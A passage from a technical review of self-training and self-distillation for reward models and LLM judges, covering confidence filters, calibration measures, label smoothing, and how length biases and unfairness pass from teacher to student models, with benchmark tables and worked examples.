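He and colleagues ran this loop for three rounds with an 80% threshold. They tested Llama3-8B (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2B (2 billion) and PairRM (0.4 billion). Llama3-8B and Gemma-2B first trained on part of the human data. PairRM, a dedicated reward model that was already finished, trained only on its own labels for a dataset of 990,000 pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench before and after self-training.

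| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, before | 90.2 | 53.3 | 39.8 | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| PairRM, after | 91.5 | 43.0 | 88.9 | 57.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-2B, before | 90.8 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2B, after | 94.4 | 35.7 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama3-8B, before | 96.1 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama3-8B, after | 98.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 84.2 |

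PairRM's average rose by 12 points, all of it from the safety category. In the other three categories, a 10-point loss on Chat Hard roughly offset the gains in chat and reasoning. He et al. suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data and that the new pairs filled the gap. This explanation is a little puzzling, since PairRM had been getting most safety pairs wrong and would presumably have mislabelled similar new ones.

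The paper attributes losses on Chat Hard to length. The Chat category tends to favour longer answers and Chat Hard tends to favour simpler ones, so improving on one can lower accuracy on the other, particularly in a small model. The paper gives this explanation for Gemma-2B, but self-training barely changed that model's Chat Hard score. The score had already fallen from 50.0% to 36.0% when the model trained on human labels, and even the full set of human labels gave only 37.5%. Training on human preferences can therefore produce this weakness without any feedback loop.

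The explanation seems to fit PairRM better. It was the smallest of the three models, it had no human labels to limit its drift during self-training, and its Chat Hard score fell while its Chat score rose. The threshold arithmetic would also predict this. Measuring how closely PairRM's scores followed response length before and after self-training would test the explanation.

Llama3-8B improved on both Chat and Chat Hard, so training on hard labels doesn't always raise one score at the expense of the other. He et al. attribute this to the model's larger capacity. Between its second and third rounds, however, its Chat score rose by 1.7 points while its Chat Hard score fell by 4.8, which may be a weaker form of the same trade-off.

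After training on the initial human labels, Gemma-2B gave the correct answer a probability near 50% on most of the remaining pairs, and it was underconfident in the middle of the range. After three rounds, those probabilities were higher and matched its actual accuracy better. The number of its own labels that passed the threshold rose from 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second. He et al. conclude that the model wasn't simply becoming more confident in its mistakes.

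That is good evidence about average calibration over the whole dataset, but this average can improve while a model becomes more confident in its errors on a minority of pairs. Gemma-2B still got nearly two-thirds of the Chat Hard pairs wrong. The confidence analysis also covers only Gemma-2B, not PairRM, whose Chat Hard score fell most.

He and colleagues then used Gemma-2B to train a chatbot. The chatbot scored 2.29 on a test graded by GPT-4 when the self-trained version chose between answers, compared with 1.76 when the earlier version did. The chatbot had only one round of training, so this was a mild test of whether it could exploit the self-trained model.

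### A reward model against its self-trained copy

An appendix by Pace and colleagues contains the closest experiment to a direct comparison between a reward model and its self-trained copy. They trained a reward model on half of a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and it agreed with people on 70.9% of held-out pairs. They then trained another on the same human data plus an equal share of new, unfiltered pairs with a teacher's hard labels. Accuracy fell to 70.2% overall, and from 78.0% to 76.6% on pairs with high-confidence human labels.

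When the new pairs were instead the teacher's best and worst of 64 answers, the two figures rose to 72.5% and 79.7%. Pairing the best answer with a random one gave only 69.5% and 76.1%. The unfiltered student's drop is small enough that chance might explain it, but the ordering makes sense. A random pair often contains two similar answers, and the teacher still has to label one as better. The best and worst of 64 usually differ enough for the teacher to rank them correctly.

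The teacher, which judged answers in pairs, was 72.5% accurate. The best student, which scored answers one at a time, matched that accuracy but did not surpass it. The student did beat the independent control, a model trained only on human labels, but some of that gain may come from learning from a more accurate kind of model. Pace and colleagues found smaller gains when the teacher also scored answers one at a time.

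Pace and colleagues also give a guarantee for their labels. If the teacher's probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough answers to choose from, the label on the best and worst pair is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. An error of at most 0.1 would guarantee at least 80% accuracy. But the guarantee depends on the teacher's largest error, and a search for the highest-scoring answer tends to find the one the teacher overrates most. A single badly overrated answer could therefore make ε large and the guarantee useless. Pace and colleagues looked for this problem with up to 64 answers and didn't find it. As the number of answers grew, the labels kept getting more accurate, as judged by GPT-4.

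Over repeated rounds, accuracy on the human pairs fell, but the answers that the reward model picked from a larger set improved. The researchers' explanation is that the human pairs contain unfamiliar answers, whereas self-training uses answers from the chatbot that the reward model will score. That is plausible, but the students may also have drifted towards preferences that the evaluator models shared. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

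### Agreement as a filter

A judge can give several verdicts on the same pair, so developers can filter by agreement as well as by confidence. *GRAM-R²* takes a majority vote over several runs, drops labels below a confidence threshold and discards malformed explanations. The judge labelled 1.5 million new pairs over three rounds. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to content and resistance to style bias, the judge scored 85.7%, against 79.2% for a judge trained on the same labelled preferences.

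Self-labelling may explain only part of that gain, because a separate model with 14 billion parameters wrote the explanations that the judge trained on, and the judge's last round of training used human-annotated data. The separate model is given each verdict before it writes a justification, so if a wrong verdict passes the filters, the judge learns both the mistake and an argument for it.

*GRAM-R²* tests exploitability by having reward models choose the best of a growing number of answers. Some chose worse answers as the number grew, especially on programming problems, but the paper's own model held up well. The test compared that model with others and not with its own earlier rounds, so it can't show whether self-training made the model harder or easier to exploit.

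*ConsistRM* also uses a pair's earlier labels to set its new one. The judge gives eight verdicts on the pair, each counted as +1 or −1, and the method adds their average to the average of the earlier labels. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label stays positive. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no training signal.

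This makes labels stable, whether they are right or wrong. If every earlier label was +1, even a unanimous reversal by the judge only brings the sum to zero, so the label can't flip in that round. Label accuracy rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the average over five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, while ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels gave 72.5. Training without the memory gave 70.4, slightly worse than no training.

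The method also reduced position bias, the tendency for a verdict to depend on which answer comes first. The share of pairs that a 4-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders, averaged over two benchmarks, rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels. An agreement filter might help more with position bias than with length bias, because swapping two answers exposes position bias but doesn't change their lengths.

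When *ConsistRM* rewarded the judge for confidence, measured by token probabilities, instead of for similar explanations, the judge's average score on the two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.4. The paper attributes this to the judge learning to produce confident but wrong text. *ConsistRM* still used human labels to remove pairs that the judge already got right in all eight attempts.

### When the most confident answers are wrong

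*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies confident mistakes in language models that learn mathematics by rewarding their own answers. In one version, the model answers each problem 16 times and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one. A softer version rewards each answer in proportion to how often it appears.

Suppose ten of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one, and two give another wrong answer. The hard rule rewards the ten and gives the four correct attempts nothing, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, an average error of 0.88. The soft rule gives each attempt in the wrong majority 0.63 and each correct attempt 0.25, for an average error of 0.59. If the ten were correct, the hard rule would make no errors, while the soft rule would have an average error of 0.31. Hard rewards are therefore more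 accurate than soft ones when the majority is right, but less accurate when it is wrong.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the hard rule did better overall.

| Training reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Soft vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
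| Two models vote together, with filters | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The hard vote raised average accuracy by 7 points (first column), but the model solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts than before training (second column). This suggests that it became more consistent but lost some correct solutions it used to find occasionally. The model trained with the soft vote lost even more of these solutions, so keeping the vote proportions in the reward did not preserve those proportions in the model.

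In a controlled test on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the total amount of error fixed. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones, and during self-training the errors shifted towards wrongly rewarded answers. Their remedy combines two models' answers and uses disagreement between them to filter out confident mistakes, so it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A student and teacher with the same starting weights and the same human data may make mistakes that are too similar.

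These results apply only partly to reward models. In self-rewarding training, the model that gives the rewards also writes the answers, so its mistakes change the answers it will grade next. The reward models in He and colleagues' study labelled a fixed set of pairs, so their mistakes could not change which answers they labelled. A reward model's mistakes do have that effect when a developer trains a chatbot against it and then has it label the chatbot's new answers.

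## Whether the student becomes more or less sure of itself

Two reward models can pick the same winner in every pair and still differ in confidence. Confidence affects which labels pass a filter, and in reinforcement learning, wider score gaps push the chatbot harder towards the answers the reward model scores higher. In most of the text tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, students became more confident than their teachers where the teachers were already confident, although in theory training on soft labels should make an overconfident model less confident.

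### Two kinds of confidence error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, researchers group verdicts by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of verdicts in a group and N is the total. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 pairs. It is 90% confident in 600 of its verdicts and gets 80% of them right, and it is 60% confident in the other 400 and gets 65% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, split the ECE into an overconfident part, here 0.06, and an underconfident part, here 0.02.

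Some confidence errors are easy to repair. If retraining doubles every score gap, a 90% preference becomes 99%. Dividing every gap by a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities without changing which response the model prefers. This is called temperature scaling, and a developer can find the right temperature with a modest set of correctly labelled pairs.

When retraining raises confidence on some pairs and lowers it on others, a single temperature can't correct both, because it either widens every score gap or narrows every one. In the earlier ridge regression example, the teacher's weights were 0.90 for length and 0.50 for a factual check, and the student's were 0.81 and 0.25. Suppose one answer is a unit higher than another on both features. If we treat the weighted sums as Bradley-Terry score gaps, the gap falls from 1.40 to 1.06, and confidence in that answer falls from 80%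 to 74%. If the answer is instead a unit higher on length but a unit lower on the factual check, the gap rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and confidence in it rises from 60% to 64%.

ECE can miss this kind of error. A model could be 80% confident in every verdict but right 95% of the time when it prefers the shorter answer and 65% when it prefers the longer one. If it prefers each equally often, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, does detect the error. It is 0.160 for this model and 0.138 for one that gives the same verdicts with 95% and 65% confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor rely on the Brier score and log loss because a model that always states the average success rate has an ECE of zero but cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

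### Soft labels as a form of smoothing

Label smoothing counters the overconfidence that hard labels encourage by replacing the 100% target with something lower, such as 90%. *GRAM* shows that, for a choice between two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap:

loss = −log P + ε · gap

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives P = 1 − ε, where P is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer and ε is the amount of smoothing. With ε = 0.1, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 2.2, and any wider gap increases the loss.

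Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argue that a teacher's soft labels act as label smoothing with a different amount for each example. They treat the teacher's output as a prior belief about the example, which the observed label updates. Suppose the human label and the teacher's probability get equal weight. If the teacher gives the human's choice 70%, the target is 85%, and if it gives 98%, the target is 99%. Ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.1 would set both targets to 90%. The benefit of per-example smoothing should carry over to reward models better than dark knowledge does, because even a two-way soft label records how close the decision was.

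Zhang and Sabuncu retrained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for ten generations, each time using only the previous model's soft labels. Accuracy generally rose, and so did the average uncertainty of the labels and the spread of confidence across examples. Log loss on test images also improved, which suggests better calibration but could also reflect the higher accuracy.

The next experiment used one teacher at a range of temperatures. The labels kept getting more uncertain as the temperature rose, but the spread of confidence stopped growing at a temperature of about 2.5, and the students' accuracy levelled off at around the same point. At very high temperatures, log loss got worse again. This fits the idea that the differences between examples matter as well as the overall softness of the labels.

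In these experiments, Zhang and Sabuncu softened only the teacher's outputs, so the student kept the lower confidence, whereas in Hinton and colleagues' method it would recover the teacher's original confidence. They found that this could make students significantly better calibrated. But a developer could get much of the benefit without retraining by dividing the teacher's scores by a suitable temperature.

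Tests of label smoothing in reward models have mostly measured accuracy. In *GRAM*, smoothing raised a 3-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%. An 8-billion-parameter judge did best on that benchmark at a smoothing setting of ε = 0.1, and more smoothing lowered its accuracy.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined which preference pairs benefit from smoothing. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different orders and averaged the score gaps. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the answer that people had rejected, even though the models had trained on those labels. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 96% of the 500 cases where the average most strongly favoured that label, but in only 16% of the 500 where it most strongly favoured the other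 answer. Smoothing helped with noisy labels as long as the researchers could identify them accurately. Self-distillation does some of this smoothing automatically, because the training target moves away from a label when the teacher disagrees with it.

Smoothing also helped with the tenth of pairs that had the widest gaps. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs with hard labels, the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Softer labels prevented this and considerably improved the model's performance. Self-distillation would probably help less here, because the teacher is almost certain about these pairs, so its labels are barely softer than hard ones.

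### When students exaggerate their teachers' confidence

For each example, Nagarajan and colleagues took the class to which the teacher gave the highest probability and recorded the probability p that the teacher and the student each gave it. They converted each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and plotted the student's value against the teacher's. If the student copied its teacher perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the log-odds are the gap between two responses' scores, so anyone with a teacher and a student could repeat this test by plotting the student's score gaps against the teacher's.

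In most of the plots, students exaggerated their teachers' levels of confidence. In all the image tasks, students tended to be even less confident than their teachers where the teachers had low confidence. In most of the language tasks, students were even more confident where the teachers had high confidence. This happened even when student and teacher had the same architecture, and even on the training examples, where the student was trained only to match the teacher. Changing the batch size, learning rate or length of training did not remove the pattern. The exceptions included some language tasks in which the teacher and student had different architectures.

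The image results agree with Zhang and Sabuncu's finding that labels grow more uncertain over generations. The language results show the opposite, and they are probably the better guide to reward models, since one of the tasks, MNLI, has only three classes and uses pairs of sentences as inputs. Shrinkage explains the drop in confidence on doubtful images fairly well, but it less easily explains why a student would become more confident than its teacher on clear cases.

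Lower confidence also has different consequences when there are only two options. An image classifier with a hundred classes may give its top class a probability of 30%, so the student can drop to 20% and still choose the same class. A reward model comparing two answers always gives the one it prefers at least 50%, so a student that drops below 50% for that answer prefers the other one.

If both patterns occurred in one reward model, a teacher's reward gaps of 0.4 and 3.0 might become 0.2 and 4.0 in the student. Confidence would fall from 60% to 55% on the close pair and rise from 95% to 98% on the clear one. No single temperature could undo both changes. If only the upward pattern occurred, more pairs would pass a confidence filter, and any confident mistakes would become harder to catch.

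The size of the gaps between rewards also matters in reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot moves away from its starting behaviour, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Some training methods cancel uniform scaling by dividing rewards by their spread within each group of answers, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's method omits that division to preserve the reward's scale. The division would not cancel a change that stretches some gaps more than others.

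Exaggeration may improve calibration when the teacher is underconfident, and lower confidence in wrong labels is justified. But the reward model that Shen and colleagues trained on clean UltraFeedback labels was already overconfident, so more confidence would make its calibration worse. Exaggeration can also accompany a loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, Nagarajan and colleagues found that distillation lowered accuracy even as students exaggerated their teachers' confidence.

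### What a badly calibrated teacher passes on

Kim, Park and colleagues distilled each of 17 image classifiers into two smaller networks. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one design and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident soft label as a mixture of a well-calibrated label and a hard one. If half the loss comes from the teacher's labels and those labels are in effect 40% hard, hard labels make up 70% of the loss instead of 50%, and the student learns less from the soft part.

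This explanation assumes the teacher is overconfident in the correct class. That is reasonable for images the teacher was trained on, but a reward model's predictions can differ from many of its training labels. When the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the additional hard label is wrong too.

The correlation might reflect other differences between the 17 teachers, so another experiment changed only the temperature. Softening the teacher's outputs before distillation raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points across six pairs of similar architectures. Calibration itself therefore seems to have a small effect.

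Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* that calibration passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy. They trained the student models on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, which cut overconfidence to about a tenth of the baseline level. The teachers had never seen such blends. The students also learned to change their predictions smoothly between images, which their teachers did not do. A student can therefore end up better calibrated than its teacher, but much of the improvement here came from the blended examples, which are harder to make from written answers than from images.

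A more direct approach is to correct the teacher's labels where they look wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, argue that a single temperature can't recover distinctions that an overconfident text classifier never learned. They fine-tune the teacher to be less certain on difficult examples. When it still prefers the wrong class, they move some of that class's probability to the correct one. Averaged over five datasets, their smallest student was 92.5% accurate, compared with 88.2% for ordinary distillation. The gain was largest on tasks with many classes. On a dataset with four news topics, the same student scored 94.1%, slightly below the 94.3% for ordinary distillation.

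The correction could do harm on preference data. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a 70% probability but the human chose B. With the paper's settings, the method moves 28 points to B, lowering the target for A to 42%. With only two options, these settings always make the target favour the human's choice. That would bring back stray labelling errors that the teacher had smoothed out, possibly in a large share of the 25% of pairs where Wang and colleagues' models disagreed with the human label.

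### Giving the same model different confidence signals

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the source of a model's stated confidence. Their language models answered factual questions and gave their confidence as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers replaced these numbers with estimates from other sources, then fine-tuned the base version of each model on its edited answers. One source was a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

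The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen3-14B. All the training questions came from TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Three other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model, rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Student trained on the original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Student trained on how often the model repeats an answer | 0.063 | 0.236 |
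| Student trained on how often the model answers correctly | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Student trained on the probe's estimate for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Student trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

Retraining the model on its own stated confidence, the case closest to plain self-distillation, changed very little. The other students each moved towards the signal they were trained on, including its mistakes. For instance, on 13% of questions the model's answers varied so much that the frequency signal underestimated accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the student trained on that signal made the same error.

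Rescaling the original model worked well on TriviaQA but much less well elsewhere. To explore why, Xi and colleagues separated the size of the confidence numbers from their ranking, meaning which questions got higher numbers than others. They first took labels based on how often the model answered correctly and replaced their numbers with the probe's, keeping the labels' ranking. This halved the student's ECE on TriviaQA but left it at about 0.23 on the other sets. When they instead kept the labels' numbers and used the probe's ranking, ECE on the other sets fell to 0.145. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar questions therefore came from better ranking, which adjusting the temperature cannot change.

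The probe's labels produced a better student than labels based on the share of correct answers, even though that share was a more accurate estimate of how well the model would do on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they come from information already inside the network, whereas the student may have to memorise the other labels question by question. If so, a reward model's own soft labels should be easy for its student to learn, whether or not they are well calibrated.

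The probe, too, used outside information. The researchers trained it on 10,000 questions with known answers, so the student indirectly benefited from those answers. A reward model that trains only on its own scores has no such source. The probe was also much better at telling which questions the model could answer than at picking the best of several answers to one question, where it did about as well as a majority vote. A reward model mostly has to choose among answers to the same question.

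Some confident mistakes survived every method. In multiple-choice tests, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer whatever order the options were in. In those cases, every source of confidence stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's confidence averaged 0.67.

### How overconfident today's judges are

Language-model judges often start out badly calibrated. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, released in mid-2025 or earlier, on 350 difficult pairs in which one answer was objectively correct. When the judges stated their confidence, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.74. Qwen3-235B did best, with 77% accuracy and an ECE of 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4 was 64% accurate with an ECE of 0.18, and GPT-4o was 50% accurate with an ECE of 0.39.

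GPT-4o's results were similar with other measures of confidence. Its ECE was 0.47 when Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten verdicts, and 0.45 when they used the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Mistral-Nemo had the highest ECE, 0.74, and was only 20% accurate. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the scoring may have counted other failures, such as unusable verdicts, as errors.

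Agnihotri and Kapoor converted the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model directly into probabilities that an answer was correct. The model predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%. This is a poor test of the model's preferences because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes these probabilities without changing any comparison. A fair test would use the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

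Their results for a 27-billion-parameter judge are more informative, since its token probabilities are meant to be probabilities. The table shows its ECE before and after they fitted a two-parameter correction (a stretch and a shift) on mathematics answers.

| Task | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.199 | 0.300 |
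| Graduate-level science | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction halved the error in mathematics and increased it in the other four areas. A correction fitted in the same way improved the company's own evaluator, which was built on the same underlying model, in all five. That evaluator still did poorly in programming, where only 74% of the answers it had originally scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the evaluator's limited information, because a model that reads code without running it can miss a bug that a hidden test would expose. Retraining the evaluator on its own scores would not expose those bugs either.

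## Whether reliance on length, style and other shortcuts is passed on

A student learns its teacher's judgments and some of how the teacher reaches them. If it matches the teacher's labels closely, it will tend to weigh length much as the teacher did, even though the labels don't record length. In the ridge regression example, retraining even raised the weight on length relative to a factual check. Experiments with image and text classifiers show that students inherit such shortcuts, though usually only in part. A student can also learn a shortcut that its teacher ignores if the distillation data make that shortcut useful.

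### How a habit passes through the labels

In the recolouring test by Ojha and colleagues, the teacher gave a picture and its recoloured version the same label 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the control and 82.1% for the student. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap, even though only the teacher had trained on recoloured pictures. To check whether distillation would make any student more consistent, the researchers repeated the test with a teacher that had not trained on recoloured pictures. That teacher's student scored considerably lower, which suggests that the first student's consistency came from its particular teacher.

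Soft labels can pass on a shortcut such as reliance on length because they record how far each example lies from the teacher's decision boundary. Suppose a reward model's score gap is 0.9 points for each unit of extra length plus 0.5 for each unit of better fact-checking. If one answer is a unit longer and otherwise equal, its soft label is 71%. If it is also a unit better on fact-checking, its label is 80%. Only weights of 0.9 and 0.5 produce both labels, so a student that matches the labels exactly also copies the length bias exactly. Hard labels would mark the longer answer as the winner in both pairs, and weights of 0.1 and 2 would fit those labels just as well.

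Ojha and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, matching the teacher's scores on enough independent examples recovers the teacher's weights. Penalties and early stopping make the copy less exact, and neural networks are not linear, but a test with identical architectures gave a similar result. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits on plain, coloured and photographic backgrounds, while the students saw only plain ones. On coloured backgrounds, the decision regions of a student trained on the teacher's soft labels overlapped with the teacher's by 67%, compared with 42% for the control.

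Inherited shortcuts may be easiest to miss on ordinary inputs. Distillation barely changed how often student and teacher chose the same class on normal ImageNet photographs. But on outline drawings, which neither had trained on, some distillation methods raised agreement between one pair of networks from 12% to at least 30%. Similarly, a self-distilled reward model could respond to unusual formatting the way its teacher does, even if it agrees with the teacher no more often than a control does on a standard benchmark.

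A student inherits harmful biases from its teacher in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a network to classify gender from face photographs, using a mix that made it about equally accurate for seven racial groups. They then distilled a teacher of the same design into it. The teacher, trained on a different mix, was more accurate on average but did poorly on one group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but raised it less for that group, which made the classifier unfair.

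In that experiment, the unfairness came from the teacher's separate training data. A self-distilled reward model and its teacher usually learn from the same human labels, so an independent control would probably already have much the same bias. The main question is then whether distillation makes that bias worse.

### Who pays for a better average

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into networks of the same design and examined the hardest classes. The table shows the difference between each student and an independent control in percentage points.

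| Data and network | Average accuracy | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 layers | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ImageNet, 34 layers | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | −0.13 | −3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | +1.93 | +2.53 |
| CIFAR-100 with some rare classes, 56 layers | +2.17 | −1.46 |

On CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised accuracy on the hardest classes as well as on average. With most examples of some classes removed, average accuracy still rose but the hardest classes got worse. Rarity alone doesn't explain the decline, because on a similarly reduced version of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the hardest class rose from 60.3% to 64.7%.

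Whether the teacher is confidently wrong seems to matter more. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the uneven CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

They found the same pattern in a task with two outcomes, predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. These models were random forests (collections of decision trees), so the result is only weak evidence about neural networks. It does show that the problem can occur with just two outcomes.

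For a reward model, the vulnerable group might be pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Distillation could lower accuracy on these pairs while raising it on the more common pairs, in which the better answer is longer. PairRM's fall on hard chat questions would fit this pattern.

Lukasik and colleagues address this by giving each class its own mixing weight. The weight is the average probability the teacher gives the correct class minus the average it gives each wrong class, or zero if that is negative. With two answers and an average probability p on the correct one, this is 2p − 1. If a reward model gives the better answer an average probability of 80% when that answer is longer but 45% when it is shorter, the teacher's labels get a weight of 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second. On the uneven CIFAR-100, separate weights raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6% and accuracy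 on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%.

The method needs reliable labels that the teacher hasn't trained on. For reward models, a developer would also have to know which groups to examine, since "A" and "B" are arbitrary positions, not meaningful classes. If the human labels favour length, using them instead won't remove the bias.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured whether students copy right and wrong answers equally. They trained more than 4,000 image, audio and text models, most of them self-distilled students and their controls. One set of controls started from the teacher's initial weights but trained independently. Another set copied a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability.

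Distilling from the empty teacher often raised accuracy the most, which suggests that much of the benefit of distillation comes from softening the labels. In many settings, the real teacher's students resembled it only slightly more than the controls did. Where they clearly resembled it, their agreement with the teacher often rose more on its mistakes than on its correct answers, and the difference grew with the mixing weight.

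Part of this asymmetry may arise because a control already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement has little room to rise there. Even so, when there are only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong verdict is right, so extra agreement with the teacher's mistakes means more student errors on those questions.

Suppose a teacher reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and a control agrees with 90% of its correct verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. The control's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If a distilled student agrees with 94% of the teacher's correct verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones, the student's accuracy is 81.2%. The two models would score almost the same on a benchmark, although the student repeats 70% of the teacher's mistakes and the control repeats 50%.

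### Why a student can keep its teacher's biases and become fairer

Temperature changes how much of the teacher's behaviour the soft labels reveal. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) distilled teachers into smaller students at a range of temperatures and counted the ImageNet classes where a student's accuracy, relative to its overall accuracy, differed significantly from its teacher's. For one pair of networks, the count fell from 314 of 1,000 classes at T = 2 to 86 at T = 10, as the student's strengths and weaknesses moved towards the teacher's. Over the same range, the number of classes that differed from an independent control rose from 77 to 408.

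Higher temperatures also made students fairer to demographic groups. One measure was the equalised odds difference, the largest gap between groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. When the models classified social media posts as toxic or harmless, the gap between racial groups was 6.4 points for the control, 6.2 for a student distilled at T = 1, 3.0 for one distilled at T = 9, and 1.1 for the teacher.

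Both findings can hold because the effect of resembling the teacher depends on how fair the teacher is. The teacher in this task was fairer than the control, so students became fairer as they grew more like it. In the experiment with faces, the teacher was less fair, and its student became less fair too. Class bias and group fairness are also different measures. A classifier can inherit its teacher's trouble telling two similar bird species apart, for example, and still be equally accurate on young and old faces.

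Copying doesn't fully explain the results, however. When the models predicted whether people in photographs were smiling, the share of positive predictions differed between age groups by 9.4 percentage points for the teacher and 8.9 for the student at a temperature of 10. The improvement also did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities were nearly uniform.

A self-distilled reward model will probably benefit less from distillation than the small students in Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's experiments. In those experiments, a large teacher could make a student fairer than a control model of the same size as the student, trained without a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher and control are the same size and learn from the same human labels, so there is little reason to expect the teacher to be less biased than the control.

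It is also unclear whether higher temperatures always make students more similar to their teachers. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared outputs on individual examples, whereas Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared accuracy by class.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives some reason to think that, at a higher temperature, the soft labels on easy pairs would reflect more of the teacher's length bias. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on quality, and a length bonus adds 0.41. At T = 1, the bonus raises the soft label from 98.2% to 98.8%, a difference that a student could easily fail to learn. At T = 4, it raises the label from 73.1% to 75.1%.

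### When a debiased teacher has a biased student

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, found that a student may learn a shortcut even when the teacher's reliance on it was removed before distillation. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear on water, for instance, a classifier that relies on backgrounds may do worst on waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, a task about the relationship between two sentences, a debiased teacher's worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, but its smaller student's was only 46.2%. The student also did worse than a small model that Lee and Lee debiased directly, without a teacher.

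This is probably because correct labels don't rule out the shortcut. If the better answer is also longer in 95% of training pairs, a student that only counts words can match an unbiased teacher's correct verdicts on those pairs. Soft labels help separate length from quality only if the ratio between the difference in length and the difference in quality varies across pairs. In the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the student could recover both weights because one pair differed only in length and the other differed in both features.

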